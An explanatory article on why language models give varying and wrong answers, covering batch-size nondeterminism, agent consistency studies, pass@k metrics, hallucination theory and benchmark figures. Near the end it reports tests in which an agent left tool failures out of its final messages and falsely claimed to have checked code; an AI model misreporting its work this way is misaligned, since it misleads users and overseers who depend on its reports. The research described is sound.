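A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and the order of addition can change between two runs. Graphics processors, the chips that usually run these models, share the work among many cores, but the operations that produce a model's text usually avoid adding the cores' results in order of arrival. Repeating the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on such a chip gives exactly the same result each time. Horace He therefore disputes the common explanation that the order changes because whichever core finishes first adds its part first.

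He instead blames the way servers group requests. To use the hardware efficiently, a server processes many users' prompts together in a batch. The best way to divide the work among the cores depends on the size of the batch. If the batch is large, one core may add up a whole list, but if it is small, several cores may each add up part of the list and then combine their totals. Splitting a list this way changes the order of the additions, which can change the last digits of the scores. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

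The server would produce the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests. It is deterministic by the earlier definition if its starting state includes everyone else's prompts. But chatbot users can't see or control other people's prompts, so the output they get still varies.

He tested how much this matters by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, a thousand times at a temperature of zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The server produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on 11 May 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Once two answers differ by a token, the model generates the next token of each from different text, so the answers can differ more as they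 continue.

Both birthplaces are right, since Queens is part of New York City. The experiment counted different texts rather than errors, so it doesn't show that this variation makes answers less accurate. But the results mean that users can't rely on a temperature of zero to repeat an answer word for word.

### Removing the variation, and what it costs

The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, a program might normally divide a list of 1,000 numbers into as many equal parts as it has spare cores. He's version always uses parts of 256, so the list becomes three parts of 256 and one of 232 however busy the server is. With changes like this to the three relevant operations, all thousand answers about Feynman were identical.

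Repeatable output takes longer to produce. On a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce a thousand short texts. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 60% longer than the standard. Thinking Machines Lab had not put much effort into optimising it, so a mature version would probably be faster. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, built on this work to offer repeatable output. Organisations that run their own models can therefore get repeatable output if they accept the slowdown, but customers of a commercial chatbot usually can't choose how its servers add numbers.

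Comparing output texts reveals a change in a model's probabilities only when one token overtakes another. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities directly to detect smaller changes. They gave exam questions to four open models with roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters, placing each question in a batch with other randomly chosen questions. They did this 50 times for each combination of model, batch size and type of chip, and recorded how much the probabilities of the ten most probable tokens changed.

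For about 90% of these tokens, the gap between the highest and lowest probability over the 50 runs was less than 0.01 percentage points. The gap reached five points for only about 1%. But these figures include many tokens with almost no chance of selection. The variation was much larger for tokens with a probability between about 0.1 and 0.9, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities is more sensitive to small score changes in that range. If rounding narrows the gap between two tokens' scores by 0.1, a probability of 0.55 drops to about 0.525, while a probability of 0.99 drops only to about 0.989.

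A probability of 0.55 for "Sydney" is in the sensitive range. For "Canberra" to overtake it at a temperature of zero, rounding would have to shift the probability by more than five points, which would be unusual but not impossible. If "Sydney" led by only a tenth of a point, the answer could easily depend on how busy the server was. Unlike temperature, rounding can change the ranking of the tokens.

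The effect probably matters less at higher temperatures, though Fu and colleagues argue that it still matters there. If the probability of "Sydney" rises from 0.55 to 0.57, the chance of a right answer at a temperature of one falls from 45% to 43%, which is small compared with the randomness that sampling already adds.

The size of the variation was similar across four kinds of chip from two manufacturers and across versions of one model with 270 million to 12 billion parameters, but it grew with the size of the batch. The tests ran each model on a single chip, in one number format and with English prompts, so they may not represent the largest commercial systems, which run on many chips at once. Fu and colleagues partly attribute the variation to the order in which the chip schedules its work, the kind of explanation that He rejects. Their experiment doesn't settle the disagreement, because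 the other questions in the batch changed too.

### Changes in the prompt and the surroundings

Two people who type the same question into a chatbot may not be sending the model the same prompt. The service may add instructions from its provider, notes from earlier conversations or passages from a web search. The provider may also have replaced the model with a newer version between the two questions. An agent's results can also differ because a web page has changed, a database has a new row or a tool takes too long to respond.

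Hydari and Iqbal stress that each of these needs a separate remedy. A fixed seed controls only the sampling. To reproduce an agent's work, a developer would also have to save the complete prompt and the model version, and replay recorded responses from every tool. Ordinary software also depends on changing data, but developers can usually test a program such as a flight search with a frozen copy of the database and expect the same list of flights each time.

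### The same answer, a reworded question and the right answer

A language model is repeatable in the strict sense if it gives the same answer every time it gets the same prompt. Someone who rarely types a question the same way twice may care more about whether the model gives the same answer when the prompt is reworded. A model can do both and still be wrong.

A model running at a temperature of zero on a server with He's changes could still answer "Sydney" every time someone types "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Canberra" every time someone types "which city is australias capital". Two people who each kept repeating their own version of the question would never see the answer change, but they would disagree about the capital. Another model might answer "Sydney" every time, however the question was worded, and its output would be repeatable but still wrong, because the capital is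 Canberra.

A third model might answer "Canberra" on one run and "The capital is Canberra, not Sydney" on the next. It fails a word-for-word test of repeatability, but it is always right. For questions with a single right answer, a model that is always right must also give answers that agree in substance, but agreement in substance doesn't make the answers right.

Conventional programs mostly avoid the problem of rewording by restricting what people can enter. A database accepts only queries written in a formal language, so typing "which city is australias capital" produces an error message every time. Language models are useful largely because they accept requests in any form, but this also means that slight differences in wording can change the answer.

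Repeatability is still useful because it lets developers compare two versions of a system without wondering whether a difference is due to chance. It also lets them reproduce a mistake, but this helps less with a language model than with the billing program, where it led them to a line containing 0.19. The answer "Sydney" comes from a calculation with billions of learned numbers, no single one of which records the capital of Australia.

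### Are varying errors easier to notice?

If an answer changes when someone asks again, at least one of the two answers may be wrong, and the person has a reason to check. In the Australian example at a temperature of one, two independent answers will disagree 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or about half, of the time. Both will be "Sydney" about 30% of the time and "Canberra" about 20%. At a temperature of zero, nobody will ever see a disagreement. For someone who doesn't know the capital but is willing to ask twice, the varying error is therefore easier to notice. (Researchers have built error detectors on this principle.)

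Comparing two answers to the same question helps only when the model's probabilities are divided. If the wrong answer, "Sydney", had a probability of 0.99, two answers would disagree only about 2% of the time, and otherwise they would almost always both be "Sydney". A disagreement also doesn't show which answer is right. A person who asks only once sees a single confident answer whether or not the probabilities are divided.

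An organisation that tests a system before using it may prefer consistent errors. Rabanser and colleagues compare two agents that both succeed 60% of the time. One always succeeds on a fixed set of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other has a 60% chance of success on every task. They argue that the first is far easier to manage, because developers can find the tasks it fails on, then fix the failures or keep the agent away from those tasks. This resembles the difference between solid and elusive faults in ordinary software.

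Errors that vary between attempts can also be unfair. In another of the paper's examples, an airline's agent handles the same refund request under the same policy five times, approving it three times and denying it twice. An airline that treated customers this way would risk damaging its reputation and possibly being sued.

Rabanser and colleagues argue for this view but don't test it. They assume that someone knows which outcomes are right, as developers with a set of graded tasks do. An organisation without a test oracle could run an agent that repeats the same errors for years and mistake its consistency for accuracy, much as the Post Office did with Horizon.

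### Fifteen models on repeated tasks

In a study presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Rabanser and colleagues measured repetition, rewording and accuracy together. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, contains 165 questions that require several steps of web browsing, work with files or calculation. People typically answer more than 90% of them correctly. The second, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. Other researchers had found mistakes, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the main analysis used only the other 26.

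Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but customers can't set it for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, so those ran with the providers' usual settings. The researchers attribute the differences between runs to causes other than sampling, such as rounding and server load. But sampling may have contributed for the reasoning models, and on GAIA the live web may have changed between runs.

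The study averages the consistency score introduced earlier, (2p − 1)², over all the tasks, with p for the share of attempts that succeed:

- At p = 0.5, the score is (1 − 1)² = 0.
- At p = 0.8, it is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36.
- At p = 1, it is (2 − 1)² = 1.

The score drops quickly, so an agent that succeeds four times out of five loses almost two-thirds of the available points. Five attempts can't split evenly between success and failure, so the lowest possible score for a task is 0.04, for two or three successes. An agent whose results were like coin tosses would score 0.2 on average, so scores from so few runs make an inconsistent agent look somewhat more consistent than it is.

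Outcome consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to use the same kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order, and the amount of computation also varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more. Some of the consistency of weak models also comes from failing a task every time, which earns a full score for consistency. This is probably why some agents became more consistent on the hardest GAIA tasks.

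To test rewording, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o, write five versions of each task in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations. One version included the phrase "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower". They then divided the accuracy on the reworded tasks by the original accuracy and capped the score at 1, so an agent that dropped from 60% to 54% would score 0.9. Scores varied widely between models. Most of the strongest models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a good deal on GAIA, possibly because the τ-bench airline tasks allow only a few sensible actions, while a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead an agent to a different web search. The latest models scored modestly better than earlier ones.

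The agents seemed to cope much better with technical faults. When the researchers made 20% of calls to tools and services go wrong, with timeouts, server errors and similar problems, most agents did almost as well as before. The researchers conclude that models handle real technical failures well but remain sensitive to superficial changes in wording. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the test software would have fixed most of the faults itself. According to the pseudocode in the paper, it could retry a failed call up to three times, with chances of recovery of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries would fail about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), leaving the agent to deal with faults in only about 2% of all calls.

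After each task, the researchers also asked the agent how confident it was, on a scale from 0 to 100. Newer models were better calibrated, and Anthropic's Claude models did best. Even so, all the agents were severely overconfident on τ-bench, and the newer Claude models were only modestly better. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only consistently underconfident model.

Discrimination, which hadn't clearly improved on GAIA, did improve on τ-bench, but from a low level. For most models, keeping only the most confident τ-bench answers worked no better than keeping a random selection. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better, and only modestly. A customer-service manager who wanted to check just the doubtful cases would have got little help from most of these agents' confidence scores.

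Over the two years that the models span, accuracy rose steadily, while the study's combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability rose only a little. Two models with the same imperfect average accuracy can fail in very different ways, so reliability needs separate measurement. Rabanser and colleagues accept that this would be unnecessary for a model that succeeded every time, but note that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks.

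The evidence comes from two sets of tasks, which are a narrow sample of what agents do. The airline set has only 26 tasks, so the result on one task changes accuracy on that set by almost four percentage points. Each set used a single program to connect the model to its tools, and other programs might produce different results. Running the models at temperature zero may also make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. The choice of measures and their weights depends partly on judgment. An earlier preprint stated the consistency calculation incorrectly, so the conference version is better for comparing figures. All three companies have released newer models since May 2026, so the results don't describe the best systems now available.

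### Success once and success every time

Test results for agents can look very different depending on how they count repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chances of at least one success in k attempts and of success in all k are

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad P(\text{all}) = p^k.$$

Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds every time. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each of five independent attempts, its pass@5 is over 99.99% and its pass^5 is 59%. A developer who reports only pass@5 can make the agent look almost perfect.

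The gap between the two measures also shows what kind of errors an agent makes. The table below compares two invented agents that both succeed on 90% of attempts:

| Agent | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| Has a 90% chance on every task | over 99.99% | 59% |
| Always succeeds on nine tasks in ten, never on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

More attempts help the first agent but make no difference to the second. The low consistency that Rabanser and colleagues found therefore also means many agents had a wide gap between the two measures.

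Measuring whether at least one attempt succeeds is appropriate when there is a way to identify the successful attempt. A programmer who asks for five versions of a function and runs each through a reliable set of tests needs only one that passes. When an agent issues refunds without review, every attempt needs to be right because any mistake takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

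In the Australian example, five answers at a temperature of one will include "Canberra" about 95% of the time, but all five will be "Canberra" only about 2% of the time. Having the correct answer among the five is of little use to someone who doesn't know the capital, because the most common answer will more often be "Sydney".

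## Why do models give wrong answers that read like right ones, and how often?

A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia writes the same kind of sentence as one that names Canberra. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. DeepSeek gave another title, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007. The real title is *Probabilistic and On-Line Methods in Machine Learning*, from Carnegie Mellon in 2001. All three invented titles were plausible for a computer science dissertation of the time.

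### Why the wording gives no clue

Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur in billions of sentences, so a model learns them very well. A person's birthday follows no such pattern, so a model can learn to write sentences like "She was born on 3 July" without learning the right date. The software picks right and wrong dates by the same procedure, so the rest of the sentence reads the same either way.

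Bayes' rule shows what this means for a reader who wants to judge an answer by its fluency:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{fluent})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{fluent})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Suppose seven in ten of a model's answers are right, so the odds that an answer is right are 7 to 3. If 99% of its right answers and 99% of its wrong answers are fluent, the ratio of those two rates is one, and seeing that an answer is fluent leaves the odds at 7 to 3. Now suppose a student is also right seven times in ten, but writes fluently in 90% of right answers and only 45% of wrong ones. The ratio is then two, so a fluent answer has odds of 14 to 3 of being right, or a probability of about 82%. Fluency can be a useful sign of correctness with human writers, and readers may carry the habit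 of relying on it over to models.

The wording can still help users if the model hedges or leaves out details it can't give reliably. "Sometime in autumn" would have been a true answer to the question about Kalai's birthday. Whether a model answers that way depends on how its developers trained it.

### From judging statements to writing them

Kalai and colleagues explain the errors of a base model (one that has only been through pretraining) by comparing two tasks, writing valid statements and deciding whether a given statement is valid. The second task is in some sense easier. They argue that a model that can't tell valid statements from false ones will also write false ones.

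They imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text, which they assume contains no errors. The other half are plausible false statements picked at random. The model's own probabilities serve as the judge. A statement counts as valid if the model's probability of writing it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The model's rate of false output, err, then has a lower bound:

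$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\mathrm{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err_test is the share of test statements that the judge gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid statements. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is only 1/364. The last term, δ, is the gap between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does. It is a weak measure of calibration. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large gap could fit the text better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

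An example shows where the 2 comes from. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of the false statements and rejects 30% of the valid ones, so it gets 20% of the test wrong. Each false statement it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than 10% of what the model writes. The judge also rejects 30% of real text, so if δ is zero, 30% of the model's output must fall below the threshold too. Valid statements can make up very little of that 30%, because there are far fewer of them than false ones and each has a tiny probability. Nearly all of the 30% is therefore false. Added to the 10% above the threshold, it makes about 40% of the model's output false, which is twice the judge's error rate.

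Anything that makes it hard to judge whether an answer is valid therefore also causes errors in the answers a model writes. Sometimes the cause is a weakness that a better model can overcome. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. They suggest that part of the difficulty is that the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. But reasoning could not have supplied a birthday that was missing from its training text.

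### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues can estimate how often a base model will be wrong about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, by counting the facts that appear exactly once in its training text. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a collection of text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two local councillors once each. Two of the ten mentions, or 20%, are of birthdays that appear only once. Turing's method therefore gives an estimate of 20% for the chance that the next birthday mentioned will be one that isn't in the collection.

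The model may make no errors about the councillors, since it can memorise a date it has seen once. But their share indicates how many other people are missing from the text. If the model gives dates for those people as readily as the text gives dates, it will be right only about once in 365 attempts.

The theorem adds corrections for chance. With at least 99% probability,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

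where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With s at 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and a hundred million examples, the second term takes off about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half. The floor is then 18%, less δ. With only a million examples, the third term alone is almost 12 points, so the theorem guarantees much less.

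Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can reach an error rate of roughly s, so the floor is close to the lowest rate such a model can reach. But the floor applies only to facts with no pattern, and to questions that come up about as often as they do in the training text. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, for example. Real training text also contains errors, which can push the rate above the floor.

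### Why guessing pays

Developers train a base model further before release, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine grade this way. The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit for an abstention, but may still score "I don't know" below a reasonable-looking answer that contains a hallucination.

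Two models might both know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. The first declines to answer the other 40. The second guesses and gets 10 of them right. It scores 70 to the first model's 60 and looks better on a leaderboard, although it gave 30 wrong answers. A company that selects models by such scores will tend to choose the one that guesses.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. An abstention still scores zero. If the model's chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is

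$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so it is worth giving. At 70% it loses 0.2 points, and at exactly 75% it makes no difference. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that would put the break-even point at two-thirds.) Under this rule the cautious model in the example still scores 60, while the one that guesses drops to 70 − 90 = −20.

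Some school and university entrance exams already deduct points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues also want the instructions to state the confidence threshold, so that one well-behaved model can do best at every threshold. They want this scoring used in the mainstream tests that developers compete on, because they doubt that another specialised hallucination test would change much while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

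This part of the paper is an argument about incentives rather than an experiment. It doesn't measure how much of the error rate comes from grading, or how far a change in grading would reduce it. It does establish that a model trained to maximise an ordinary test score has no reason to abstain. (Whether training can teach a model to abstain at the right moments is a separate matter.)

### Can developers eliminate hallucination?

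Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that no model can always be right, whatever its size or design. Their main proof begins with a list of all the models under consideration and a list of all possible questions. They define the true answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer. They do the same for the second model and the second question, and so on down the list. Every model is then wrong about at least one question.

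The proof uses a long-accepted mathematical method, but the "truth" in it is a function constructed to differ from the models' answers. It shows that no such list includes a model for every conceivable set of right answers, which doesn't mean that a particular model must get a question about the real world wrong. The constructed function is also computable, so a program outside the list could answer every question correctly.

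According to a second theorem, each model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. The printed proof uses the formula k mod (k + 1) to choose which model to contradict on input k. This formula always equals k, so the proof contradicts each model only once. The proof is easy to repair by going through the models in an order that returns to each one infinitely often. The repaired version has the same limitation, because the truth is again a function chosen to contradict the models.

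Another argument starts from the fact that no program can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Mohsin and colleagues show that any model that answers yes or no to every such question will make infinitely many mistakes. Each question has a correct answer, but the theorem applies only to models that never decline to answer. A system that runs the program for a day, says "it stops" if it has stopped, and otherwise says "I don't know" will never be wrong.

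Their point about size matters more for ordinary use. A model of limited size can't store every arbitrary fact in an unlimited world, and learning more unrelated facts takes more examples. No future model will therefore know everything, but a model could still decline the questions it can't answer.

Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that looks up answers in a database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. This system doesn't hallucinate. Their lower bound on errors doesn't rule it out, because it would fit ordinary text very badly.

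The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because the impossibility proofs cover systems that must answer every question, while Kalai and colleagues consider systems that may decline. Mohsin and colleagues themselves write that refusing an undecidable question reveals incompleteness, and they use "hallucination" only for attempts to answer it. Kalai and colleagues are right on the narrow point that a language system can avoid hallucinating, but their example is very different from a general chatbot. A chatbot that has to stay useful must identify which of its answers are doubtful, and each time it gets this wrong, it either gives a wrong answer or withholds a right one.

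### Factual questions without search

The company Artificial Analysis measures this trade-off with a test called AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its main score, which ranges from −100 to 100, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. This amounts to a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

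The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread because it excludes the questions a model answered correctly. It is the share of wrong answers among the remaining questions. For two leading models of 2026, the table compares this rate with the share of wrong answers among all questions, which is the share of right answers minus the main score. Responses that were neither right nor wrong were mainly abstentions.

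| Model | Right | Wrong | Remainder | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 37/43 = 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 24/33 = 73% |

So GPT-5.5 was wrong on 37% of the questions, not 86%. It had the highest share of right answers in Artificial Analysis's April results but the third-highest main score, 20, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 26. A leaderboard that counted only right answers would have ranked it first, as expected from Kalai and colleagues' argument.

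A low hallucination rate isn't enough to make a model useful either. In early September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list, at 1%. It must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly, and a model of that size probably can't answer many.

The best results have improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, had a top score of 44. At its highest reasoning effort setting, its hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its share of right answers was four percentage points higher (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so a model can give fewer wrong answers without giving fewer right ones.

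Other new models have moved in the opposite direction. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the test than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. Anthropic similarly found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 on questions without search. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

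In November 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported a still lower rate for this Google model, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If the 4.2% follows the company's usual definition, the model gave wrong answers to at most 0.042 × 55%, or about 2.3%, of all the questions. That would be strong evidence that a capable model can abstain on most of what it doesn't know. But the report is a brief news item, and its summary says that the model hallucinates "4.2% of the time", which confuses the two denominators.

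The result also comes from a test that Artificial Analysis revised in October, removing questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. This lowered most scores even though the models hadn't changed. Across 86 models, scores on the published and secret questions differed by 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that models had memorised the published ones.

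### Single claims and whole answers

People usually ask chatbots for more than one fact at a time. An answer with several claims can be wrong in several places, so the share of wrong answers is higher than the share of wrong claims. Aigazine, a news site, relayed figures from OpenAI for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model from the end of 2025. On prompts that resembled ordinary ChatGPT use, 0.8% of its claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. If errors were independent, seven or eight claims per response would be enough to produce that gap:

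$$1 - 0.992^{7.4} \approx 0.058$$

In practice, errors probably cluster in difficult answers, so the typical response may contain more claims than this. The first figure matters to someone who copies a single date from an answer, and the second to someone who forwards the whole answer.

Longer answers can cancel out an improvement in the accuracy of each claim. According to karozieminski, a newsletter that discussed OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5, individual claims were about 23% more likely to be right than with GPT-5.4, but the chance of an error somewhere in the response had improved by only 3%. The newer model put more facts into each answer. For example, an answer with ten claims, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, has a 9.6% chance of containing an error. If the model cuts the error rate per claim to 0.77% but makes thirteen claims, the chance is still 9.6%.

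OpenAI's newest results, in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), come from a deliberately difficult test based on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. The company measured how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the one the user had reported. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at settings with little reasoning. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in normal use. They are useful for comparing the two models but not for estimating how often Astra gives users a wrong answer.

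### News, search and references

Search gives a model access to facts it hasn't learned, but the model can still misread or miscalculate them. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. Its main result, cited in *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), was that 45% of the responses had at least one significant problem. These problems included misquoted or invented sources, so the share of responses with a false statement about the news itself may have been lower.

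A more recent test in Britain covered public facts that change over time. The fact-checking charity Full Fact asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, for a total of about 7,700 answers. *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study by TRT Haber, gives no overall error rate but says that the chatbots were usually right. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had succeeded him in July. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The women's team won its latest European title in 2025.

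On 4 August, Gemini wrongly reported that 12,210 migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the year's total of 14,526 up to 1 August. The subtraction was correct, but the total included arrivals on 1 August, so the result covered January to June plus one day in August. Someone who checked both source figures and the arithmetic could still have missed the mistake. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, said the main problem was that right, outdated and wrong answers all came in the same confident tone.

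Kalai and colleagues also expect some errors to remain when models can search. Ordinary grading still rewards a model for guessing when it finds nothing useful, and search doesn't correct a miscalculation like Gemini's. In the Taiwanese opinion piece *AI幻覺問題真的解決了嗎*, 張 (2026) cites a February 2026 study in which even the best model had an average hallucination rate of 30.2% with web search. 張 doesn't name the study or say whether the rate refers to claims or answers, so the figure is hard to interpret.

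Some well-known errors have become rare. Researchers retested 50 published findings about language models on 20 models released since mid-2024, and found that the newest almost never cite academic works that don't exist. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarised the analysis in November 2026, after the journal *Nature* reported it. The analysis had not been peer reviewed. A model may also cite a real work that doesn't support its claim, which is a different error.

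Invented references still turn up. According to Voss, a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. This doesn't contradict the retest, because the tracker counts only cases that somebody noticed, out of an unknown number of legal documents that people wrote with AI. Many of those cases may also have involved older models.

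### Why the rates don't form a ranking

張's article gives hallucination rates as low as 0.7% for leading models on certain tests and as high as 88% for legal questions. It also reports that an overall rate fell from 38% in 2021 to 8.2%. An overall rate means little unless the set of questions is fixed, because adding easy questions would lower it even if the models stayed the same.

One model's error rate can differ widely between tests, even when the same developer reports them, so none of the following figures is a general error rate. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports results on two sets of factual questions. On 100Q-Hard, a difficult set, the model without search answered 60.1% of questions correctly and said it was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. On ECLeKTic, a set in several languages, it said it was unsure on 55.2%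 and was wrong on 12.1%. *Honesty & Hallucinations* also reports that when questions contained a false assumption, the model rejected the assumption 80% of the time.

Two error rates are comparable only if both tests used similar questions, gave the models the same tools, counted the same things as errors and divided by the same kind of total. Tests by different organisations rarely meet these conditions. Comparisons within one version of one test are much safer, but even these may not hold for a user whose questions are easier or more specialised.

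### Longer tasks

The chance of an error grows with the number of steps an agent takes, just as it grows with the number of claims in an answer. If an agent takes 100 independent steps and has a 99% chance of getting each one right, it has a 37% chance of making no errors. To have an 80% chance of completing the task without an error, it would need to get each step right about 99.78% of the time.

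Meeting several requirements at once is harder than meeting any one of them. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra met every criterion in 31% of attempts on a test of reasoning about professional documents, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that met each of ten independent criteria 89% of the time would meet all ten in about 31% of attempts.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the effect of task length more directly. It records how long skilled people need for each task, then estimates how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that the chance of success falls to 80% at a task length of about 3 hours and to 50% at a length of at least 16 hours. These are hours of human work, and the agent may finish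 much sooner. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its current collection has too few tasks that long.

If the risk of failure per hour were constant, the gap between the 50% and 80% task lengths would be smaller. A model with a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task would have a 0.5^(h/16) chance of completing a task of h hours, which reaches 80% at about 5 hours. The measured figure is 3 hours, and even at that length the model fails one task in five. One likely reason the figure is lower is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so the model fails some fairly short ones. The same formula would put the 99% point at about 14 minutes, though METR's figures don't test this.

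The calculation with 100 steps also assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. Real agents can correct earlier steps, so the steps aren't independent. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step found and fixed half its errors before they affected the result, its chance of finishing the task correctly would rise from 37% to about 61%. If it fixed nine in ten, the chance would be about 90%. An agent that writes software can often find and fix its errors, because a faulty line may produce an error message or fail a test.

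Agents don't always pass such warnings on to the user. OpenAI gave models tasks that would normally require a search while the search tool was unavailable, and counted how often the final message failed to mention this. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as Astra. The agent could see that the tool had failed, but a user who read only such a message could not. OpenAI also selected coding tasks likely to elicit false reports, such as a model claiming to have checked something it hadn't. Sol gave misleading reports four times as often as Astra.

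## Can a model tell when it is likely to be wrong, and does it say so?

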